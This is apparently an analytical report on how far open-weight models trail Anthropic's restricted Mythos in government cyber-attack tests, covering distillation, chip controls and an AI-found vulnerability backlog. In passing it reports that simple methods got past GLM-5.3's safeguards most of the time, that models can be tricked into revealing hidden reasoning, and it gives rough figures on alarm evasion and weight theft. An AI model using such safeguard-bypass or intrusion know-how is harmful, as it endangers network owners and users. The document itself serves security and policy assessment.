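*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the three networks. AISI set up the first, Doing Life, following basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside with no password, and the machines have up-to-date software. Zero Energy is the hardest. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker, and a security review found no known way in.

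| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doing Life, complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, average step reached | 20 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 (best attempt reached step 21) |
| Zero Energy, complete attacks | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These results support AISI's word "comparable", but there are too few attempts to rank the two models. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The failures on Zero Energy are also inconclusive, because a model that completes the attack one time in ten would still fail all 12 attempts 28% of the time.

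Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in fees, not counting failed attempts. If failed attempts cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version once failures are included. The true cost could be higher, because a failing model may keep working until it uses up its allowance of 200 million tokens.

Those prices are for Moonshot's own service, where the company can see what its customers do. Running the model privately takes a lot of hardware. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts the model at about three trillion parameters, which makes it much larger than GLM-5.3.

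AISI put Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months behind Mythos 5 in hacking ability, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. On Raschka's measure of general ability, it was only about two months behind when its weights were released. Moonshot had cut hacking data from the model's training, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a model that Anthropic still restricted.

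### Counting from Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 143 days (4.7 months) later, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's on 4 November, 211 days (6.9 months) after the announcement. Which release ended the lead depends on what counts as a comparable model, and an even earlier model qualifies on one test.

| Test of "comparable" | First open-weight model known to pass | Time after 7 April |
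| --- | --- | --- |
| Completes The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts | Kimi K3 | 111 days (3.6 months), if Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned |
| Builds complete exploits without human help, in Anthropic's judgement | GLM-5.3 | 143 days (4.7 months) |
| Matches Mythos 5 on AISI's newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 days (6.9 months) |

Completing The Last Ones once is the easiest of these tests. Kimi K3 did it in one of ten attempts, while the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received finished it six times in ten.

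The reliability gap in those figures matters less to an attacker who can retry without consequences. A model that succeeds one time in ten needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds six times in ten needs three. The joint test did not report a cost for Kimi K3, but at AISI's July prices 22 runs would cost about $26 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $1,000 with GLM-5.2.

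GLM-5.3 is the right comparison for a browser maintainer, who mainly needs to know when attackers can turn a flaw into an exploit. But the only evidence that it came close to Mythos Preview is Z.ai's own figures and the judgement of Anthropic, which did not publish an estimate of the lag in months.

Mythos 5 is the stronger model, so matching it is the strictest standard. Epoch AI described it as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro had therefore probably matched Mythos Preview at attacking networks by 4 November. AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach this level, but did not test exploit-building in that study. A model that matches Mythos 5 at moving through a network could still be worse at attacking a well-protected browser.

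A company planning to protect its own network could therefore reasonably say the lead lasted almost seven months, but a software maker should assume it lasted less than five, because overestimating the lead would leave its users exposed.

### What the simulated networks leave out

The main omission from AISI's networks is staff who watch for attacks and respond to them. In a real company, someone might notice a warning, disconnect a machine and change the passwords. AISI's models also face no penalty for setting off alarms, so they have no reason to avoid them.

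Active defenders could change the measured lag as well as the success rate. In an invented example, two models complete a 23-step attack equally often when nobody is watching, but one sets off an alarm at 2% of its steps and the other at 10%. If defenders stop an attack at the first alarm, the first model would get through all 23 steps unnoticed 63% of the time and the second 9%. AISI's results do not show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro or Mythos 5 sets off fewer alarms, so their success rates against a defended network could be far apart.

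Repeated attempts become more costly too. The 22 attempts that a weak model might need would give defenders 22 chances to notice the attacker.

Two other simplifications make the tests easier than a real attack. The designers built a route into The Last Ones and both versions of Doing Life, so there was always one to find. On The Last Ones and the basic version of Doing Life, the model also started inside the network. AISI's December networks included no cloud services, which many companies now depend on, and it is unclear which way that affects the result.

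AISI therefore claims only that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 can attack small networks with basic protection. It says neither can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. Many small organisations have no more than basic protection and nobody watching for attacks at night, so the tests may be fairly realistic for them.

### Safeguards on the tested models

None of the recent Chinese models had safeguards that would have stopped a determined attacker. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks whose wording did not reveal a harmful purpose. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

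Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of the work in the joint British and American test. GLM-5.3 refused some requests, but Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic designed and ran that comparison, so an independent repeat would be useful. Martin reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's December test and that the testers did not need to modify it.

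The testers switched off some or all of the safeguards on the closed models to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers get a version that blocks much of this hacking work. A measured lag of five months therefore means that the American developer, its approved partners and perhaps some governments had the ability five months before it appeared in an open-weight model. A criminal with an ordinary account may not have had it until a similar model became available to download.

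A new open-weight model can increase that criminal's hacking ability by much more than the lag suggests. In July, GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker than GPT-5.5 without safeguards, but it could still have been more useful to an attacker whose requests GPT-5.5 kept refusing.

### Better tools for weaker models

AISI gave every model the same standard set-up in December, which makes the comparison fair but may not reflect how attackers work. In July it said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had not tuned its set-up for them.

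The security company AISLE thinks good tooling can make up much of the difference. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported AISLE's claim that its system of AI agents was outperforming Mythos in several tests. If so, a group with such a system could have had some of Mythos Preview's abilities before any open-weight model matched it, and the lead over that group would have been close to zero.

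AISLE's published evidence is mostly about finding flaws, so it is of little use for judging whether a model can attack a whole network. Such an attack requires the model to sustain a plan for hours, and GLM-5.2 stalled a third of the way through The Last Ones.

Tools also help the stronger model. Suppose a weak model alone finds 20 of 100 flaws and a strong one finds 50. If better tools raise those figures to 50 and 80, the weak model now matches what the strong one did alone, but the gap is still 30 flaws. Tools shorten the lag only if they help weaker models more. Even if they don't, they can let attackers with weaker models reach a past frontier level sooner, which is what matters to defenders racing to fix flaws at that level.

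### The forecast for 2027

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that advises organisations on computer security, expects open-weight models to match the best closed models of late 2026 sometime in 2027. Martin and Faisal both report the forecast, which AISI cited alongside its December results.

AISI's lag figures also imply that an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability in 2027. Astra was available by 17 November 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would mean a match between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Even with the longer lags of 2025, six to ten months, an open-weight model would match it by mid-September.

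Such a model would be much more dangerous than Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completed the attack on Zero Energy in every run they finished, although that network had no planted route and no known weakness. Installing every available fix might therefore not be enough to keep such a model out of an unmonitored network.

The forecast assumes that followers will match the latest jump about as quickly as they matched earlier ones. They matched Mythos Preview's jump within seven months, at the slow end of AISI's range. That is one case, and the next jump could take longer to match if followers lack the chips or training methods behind it.

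## How followers catch up, and what can slow them

Followers catch up partly because any given ability gets cheaper to build each year, and partly because they learn from the leaders' methods and from the answers their models give. American officials mostly attribute China's catching up to copied answers. Copying probably saves Chinese developers some months, but they could get much of the same benefit in other ways. Limits on chips are harder for them to get around.

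### Published methods

A follower can skip much of the research if it knows which methods work. It can learn this from papers, from researchers who change employers, or from a rival's success, which proves that something can be done. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several rivals had reasoning models within months. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, may have needed only a tenth as much computation to train as o1, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

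Leaders try to slow this route through secrecy, but the AlphaFold team worked from only limited public information. Secrecy does force followers to run their own experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy finished recipes. Even a follower that learned everything on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

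### Falling cost

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training. The access effect lets developers with smaller budgets achieve an existing ability. The performance effect lets the largest investor build a better model with the budget it already has. The largest investor therefore tends to reach each new ability first, and it can stay ahead indefinitely even though others later gain the same abilities.

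Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. This gives a rough idea of how long a follower with less compute would need if it relied on falling cost alone:

lag in months = 12 × log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain)

The yearly gain is sixfold if the follower's compute stays constant, and 18-fold if its compute also triples every year, which is a hypothetical rate.

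| Leader's compute compared with the follower's | Lag if the follower's compute is constant | Lag if it triples each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 7 months |
| 3 times | 7 months | 5 months |
| 2 times | 5 months | 3 months |

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If falling cost were the only thing helping followers catch up, a tenfold gap would imply a lag of 10 to 15 months, but the measured lags in 2026 were mostly four to seven months. Something else must also be helping them, unless the gap in compute for individual models is much smaller than the gap in spending.

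Running a model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from a year or less earlier. It warned that developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

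If hacking ability followed the same pattern, a gaming computer could run an equal of Mythos Preview by about April 2027. The models that have come close so far are much larger. Cornelißen describes a program, colibri, that runs GLM-5.2 in about 25 GB of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed. This makes it slower, which is a serious handicap in a long attack that can take millions of tokens.

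### Further training of an existing model

A developer first trains a base model to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, it then teaches the model to be useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 only two months apart, and says that they share a base model and that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training.

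*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai gave the model long software tasks in simulated workspaces. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build some of them. Another agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

Some training tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and Z.ai said the model's hacking ability grew faster than expected. On ExploitGym, a test of building exploits, it went from solving 29 of 869 tasks to solving 105. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can automatically check whether an exploit takes control of the test program.

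Other companies can do the same with any model they can download. Fortune (2026) reported that the American company Cursor had built its coding agent Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. In Fast Company Middle East, Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says the gap between open and closed models is shrinking largely because developers improve models after their first release.

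### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer writes questions, collects a stronger "teacher" model's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains a "student" model to reproduce the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents that found several examples. In one, from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba.

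The teacher's reasoning is more valuable than its final answers because the student can learn the method from it. American companies usually hide the full reasoning, so a developer that wants it has to trick the model into revealing it.

Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that distillation matters most before reinforcement learning begins. If a model never solves a certain kind of problem, reinforcement learning has no successes to strengthen. Training on good answers from a teacher model can get the model to succeed occasionally. It can then improve through its own attempts, which the teacher's answers can't replace.

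Distillation is legal and common, and American developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. Chinese developers are accused of using false accounts to break those terms.

### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. The last column below assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range Lambert used for Moonshot and MiniMax.

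| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |

Nobody has independently verified these counts, and they leave out any use of other companies' models. OpenAI had also accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

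In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Quartz, 2026). Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because the two models came out too close together.

On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, adding StepFun and Z.ai to the four that Anthropic had named. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They said that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it had directed them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports some of the details.

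None of the six companies answered requests for comment, but China's Ministry of Commerce said in July that there was no evidence for the charges and that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain their progress. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that after the September advisory, the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

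Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. AsiaOne reported that at talks in Chengdu in July they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

### How much distillation explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

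In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert wrote that the amount of text Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he considered DeepSeek's share negligible. For comparison, his own team used about 20 billion tokens at the equivalent stage of training its open model Olmo 3.

A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 73% on a mathematics test where DeepSeek-R1 scored 80%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained the same way, scored only 29%. From this and other patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this kind of training, called distillation, shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but does not remove it.

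Reducing the disadvantage from tenfold to threefold would shorten the lag by five to eight months, based on the arithmetic in the cost table above. Distillation could therefore account for much of the difference between the lag implied by the compute gap and the lag testers measured. This estimate is rough because the published methods and further training described above would also help explain the difference.

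The history of the gap counts against the stronger American claim. SCSP estimates that Chinese models trailed by about 26 ECI points in September 2023 and only 3 in January 2025. The advisory dates the earliest campaigns to late 2024, so they had little time to contribute to this narrowing. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged campaigns were expanding, though it might have grown more without them. SCSP also warns that the narrowing does not prove distillation caused it.

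Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that cutting Chinese developers off would not slow them much. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, which worked but was less efficient. Chinese companies could also pay experts to write example answers, as American companies do. Beren works for a developer that uses distillation, which brings practical experience but also a stake in the question. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open-weight models can increasingly serve as teachers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, which would hurt independent companies more than large technology companies with their own data.

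Both sides could be partly right, because a developer that had to stop distilling might lose less time than distilling now saves it. A company that now saves six months, for example, might lose only two if it found other teacher models and hired experts.

Distillation explains hacking skill less well, because American filters block many of the useful requests and GLM-5.3 improved by practising on its own tasks.

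### Blocking the copying

A developer can look for and close groups of accounts that send similar questions in bulk. But the accused companies spread their requests over thousands of accounts and used resellers known as transfer stations, which hide who is asking. When one route closed, requests automatically moved to another. SCSP reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. Lambert thinks it is almost impossible to stop distillation completely as long as companies let other people's software query their models.

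The security agencies suggested that developers secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. This could spoil the distillers' training data without alerting them, but The Next Web points out that honest customers who came under suspicion would also unknowingly get worse answers. Hiding a model's reasoning, as Google did with Gemini, harms fewer people. Lambert says Google probably did this because it feared distillation.

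In April a White House memo promised to share information about distillation campaigns and help companies coordinate against them. Lawfare found these measures underwhelming.

Restricting a model to approved users is the strongest protection, and Mythos Preview partially tests it. Ordinary customers could not query the model, yet comparable open-weight models appeared within seven months, so followers probably did not need to copy it directly. They could still learn from Anthropic's weaker models and, from June, Fable 5, so this does not show how they would have done without any American models to learn from.

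### Staff and stolen weights

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, but this probably helps the leaders as much as the followers. Epoch AI says most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios reported.

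Stealing a model's weights would be far more damaging, because the thief would get the model's full ability at once. The main American accusations of 2026 concerned copied answers and restricted chips, not stolen weights. That is only weak evidence that no theft has happened, since a victim might not notice a theft and a state would have good reason to keep one secret.

Developers can make model weights harder to steal by limiting which employees may read them and how much data may leave the company's network. The weights of a model the size of GLM-5.2 take up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in under four hours. If security systems capped outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take about five months, which is longer than some of the leads measured in 2026. The cap would do little against an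 employee who could carry the weights out on a disk.

### Limits on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and announced tighter restrictions on 16 November 2026. By the same arithmetic as before, halving a follower's compute would delay it by three to five months.

Chinese developers talk about the shortage "all the time", according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The difference in compute may also be growing. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

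But four years of controls have not produced a steadily growing lag. One reason is that China makes chips of its own. TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei chips. DeepSeek's V4 can run on Huawei chips, and in July Fortune described a large new Huawei computing system as a sign that China is building more of the hardware it needs.

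Developers can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. The controls make distillation more attractive, because each answer from an American model is produced on American chips that a Chinese company cannot buy. Lambert points out that opening forbidden accounts is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. He still thinks restricting chip sales would slow Chinese developers far more than fighting distillation. Epoch AI expects the controls to help keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years.

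### Matching a model and serving it

A shortage of chips may limit how many people can use a follower's model more than it delays the model. A company trains a model once, but every answer to a customer takes more computing. Copying can reduce the work of training, but the follower still needs chips to serve its customers.

Suppose a follower with 10,000 chips needs 90 days to train a model and can then use those chips to serve a million customers. With only 5,000 chips, it would need 180 days and could serve 500,000 customers. If it used answers from a rival's model to cut the training work by two-thirds, it would finish in 60 days, sooner than with 10,000 chips and no such help, but it could still serve only 500,000 customers. These figures are invented, and real training would benefit less, because reinforcement learning requires the model being trained to generate huge numbers of attempts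 on the follower's own chips.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the American frontier on several general tests, but in July, within three days of the model's launch, the company ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers. Publishing the weights partly solved the problem, since other companies could then run the model on their own machines. Chan says publishing weights gives a developer the use of hardware that others have paid for.

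Chip controls therefore protect America's commercial lead more than they protect software users from attack. A criminal group needs only enough hardware for its own use, and it can rent that outside China. Even repeated attempts at a network attack were cheap at AISI's July prices. The controls matter more against a government that wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once.

### Holding back weights and hacking data

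A developer of open-weight models can lengthen the lead directly by publishing its weights later, but Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was too short to repair most flaws. Cornelißen found that, ten days before the release, 2,383 of the 2,436 flaws on Z.ai's public register were still undisclosed.

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 68 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's, so even if Z.ai had never released its model, defenders would probably have gained only about ten weeks. Longer delays need several developers to agree, and each has a commercial reason to release first.

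Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This may partly explain why the model lagged further in hacking than in general ability, although different organisations measured the two lags with different tests.

The filtered model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, probably because much of its hacking skill came from programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Other people can also train the missing skill back in. GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training can add to an existing model, although few criminal groups could afford to retrain a model with about three trillion parameters.

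### Restricting Chinese open models

American officials have considered restrictions on the developers and on open models. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table" for companies that distil American models on an industrial scale (Noqta, 2026). He also mentioned the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named on it. In August Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be looking for ways to regulate open models.

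Supporters of restrictions can point to the security risk. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned after GLM-5.3's launch that open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with these models, so it would gain commercially from limits on them. Sanctions could make it harder for a Chinese developer to buy hardware or sell its services abroad, which could slow its next model.

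A ban on using the models would mostly affect law-abiding companies, including those that use the models to check their own software. It would affect attackers much less, because they can ignore it and keep the copies they have already downloaded. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged the government not to cut off their access, according to China's Ministry of Commerce. bayesiansapien (2026) cites Lambert's estimate that American developers would need more than six months to build a replacement for what Chinese open-weight models provide.

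Restrictions would lengthen the lead most if they led Chinese developers to stop publishing their models' weights. Epoch AI noted in April that Alibaba was already moving towards closed releases, but in July President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing".

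## How many flaws were found and fixed during the lead

By 26 August, two days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Anthropic knew of 421 fixes for flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Mozilla had fixed about 300 more flaws that it had found in Firefox with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's other partners may have fixed thousands in their own products, but they have published too little for outsiders to count them.

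By November, Anthropic's list of suspected flaws found by AI models in open-source software had grown to nearly 38,000, and maintainers had fixed fewer than 2% of them.

### Two separate counts in May

On 22 May, six weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic published results for its partners and for open-source projects. The roughly 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

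Anthropic itself had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it tracked those findings separately on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first version, which listed 1,596 reports to 281 projects, with known fixes for 97 of the reports, or 6%. Schneier complained in June that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched, and he was right about the open-source reports.

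Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days Anthropic allows for a fix, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were already overloaded. The deadline explained only part of the shortfall. By November, long after the 90 days had passed for the May reports, the share of all reports with a known fix had risen to only 12%.

### The dashboard from May to November

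The latest version of the dashboard, dated 2 November, covers 680 projects (Anthropic, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave the same totals for reports and fixes on 30 November. The August figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), one of several audits by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck.

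| Open-source findings | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reports to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 421 | 629 |

A candidate is a suspected flaw that a model has found and nobody has yet checked. Six outside security firms try to reproduce candidates and then write reports on the real ones. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, and 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had been reported to maintainers. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without this review, often because the maintainers had asked for all findings. Maintainers had answered 3,635 of these 5,087 reports in total.

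If none of the direct reports also went through review, the candidates divide as follows.

| Position on 2 November | Findings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither reviewed nor reported | 28,365 | 75% |
| Reviewed and rejected | 367 | 1% |
| Confirmed, no report sent | 4,147 | 11% |
| Reported, no known fix | 4,458 | 12% |
| Fixed | 629 | 2% |

Most findings were therefore waiting for someone to check them. Some of the 28,365 are duplicates or findings that Anthropic has withdrawn. Some of the 4,147 confirmed findings need no report because the maintainer already knew of the flaw. Anthropic says that it and the security firms lacked the capacity to report many others.

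### How long the backlog would take

The outside firms reviewed 1,368 findings, about 20 a day, in the 68 days between the August and November versions, according to the totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). At that pace they would need almost four years to review the 28,365 waiting candidates, even if the models found nothing more. Over the same period, the models added about 174 candidates a day, nearly nine times as many as the firms reviewed.

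In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send all its findings to maintainers. By November the figure had risen to over four years, because the list of findings had grown and the average pace of reporting had slowed slightly.

Faster review would mostly shift the backlog to the maintainers. They fixed about three flaws a day between August and November, and at that pace they would need four years to clear the reports they already had. The number of reports more than doubled over those 68 days, but fixes fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.1 a day. If 94% of the candidates awaiting review were also real and needed fixing, maintainers would need more than 30 years to clear the whole list at that pace.

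These estimates are probably too high. Many findings will turn out to be minor or need no security fix, and Anthropic may not know about every fix. But the lead over open-weight models lasted five to seven months, so even if the estimates are ten times too high, most of the list would still have been unfixed when the lead ended.

Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw does not necessarily contradict this, because it includes only flaws that had already been patched. When Anthropic published the figure in May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported.

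### Why the partners' fixes are missing

The dashboard covers only open-source software, and the partners can fix their own products without saying how they found the flaws.

Anthropic also withheld details of the partners' findings to protect users. Such details customarily stay private for about 45 days after a fix. In May, Anthropic promised to say much more once users had widely installed the partners' fixes.

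Public vulnerability records do not fill the gap. The standard record, a CVE, usually describes a single flaw. But Mozilla grouped 316 bugs it had found internally in Firefox 150 into three CVEs, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Some other browser makers publish no CVEs for flaws they find themselves. Counting CVEs will therefore miss most of the repairs at the kind of company Anthropic chose as a partner.

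The partners appear to have repaired many flaws. In May, Anthropic said that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Neither figure shows how many of the repairs depended on Mythos Preview.

### VulnCheck's audit

VulnCheck calls the November results "a staggering failure". It sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it found real problems in Anthropic's figures.

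Anthropic's two totals for fixed flaws disagree. Besides the dashboard, Anthropic keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. In September, Garrity noticed that the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger only 202. By November the figures were 629 and 217. Cornelißen explains that the dashboard total includes every fix that a maintainer has released, even if the maintainer never answered the report, while the ledger total counts only entries with the status "fixed".

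The larger figure is probably closer to the truth, because VulnCheck traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's number of fixes, and maintainers usually publish a CVE when they release a fix. This also weakens VulnCheck's most striking comparison, in which Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but only 15 fixes. The dashboard shows 208 new fixes, which is still very few compared with the number of findings.

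VulnCheck also misread the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. If someone outside had already reported the flaw, Anthropic marks its entry as withdrawn instead. There were 419 withdrawn entries, including some that Anthropic had merely edited and entered again.

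The duplicates still took up maintainers' time. Poireault reported that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings to maintainers who had asked for them in bulk. The November dashboard showed only 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. So perhaps a third of those reports either repeated a flaw Anthropic had already reported to the maintainer or were later withdrawn.

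VulnCheck is right to question the true-positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. The rate rose from 91.4% in August to 94.2% in November, while the number of rejected findings fell from 432 to 367. That number can't fall if new reviews are simply added to old ones, so Anthropic must have reclassified at least 65 old rejections or dropped them from the count. Its notes on the November update don't mention this.

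Even a correct rate would be weak evidence of how useful the findings were. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even when the maintainer already knew about it or sees no need to fix it. Claude also gave higher severity ratings than maintainers did. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

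### Five curl flaws that became one

Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl shows that "confirmed" findings can be wrong. In the spring, Mythos Preview searched curl and produced five findings labelled as confirmed vulnerabilities. After hours of checking, curl's maintainers decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug with no security risk, and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

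A larger batch in the autumn gave a similar result. Anthropic sent curl 45 unreviewed reports through OSS Scanner, the free service it began in October. By VulnCheck's count, curl had published 34 of them by early November. It had judged 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be low-severity vulnerabilities, and had not yet decided on the other nine.

On his blog page, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg writes that 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's true-positive rate. But only six of the 25 reports that curl had judged (24%) described a vulnerability. Most of the rest were bugs that no user had ever run into and no attacker could use. Fixing them improved curl slightly but took time from more serious work. Stenberg called the findings trivial in severity and said curl might reconsider taking part.

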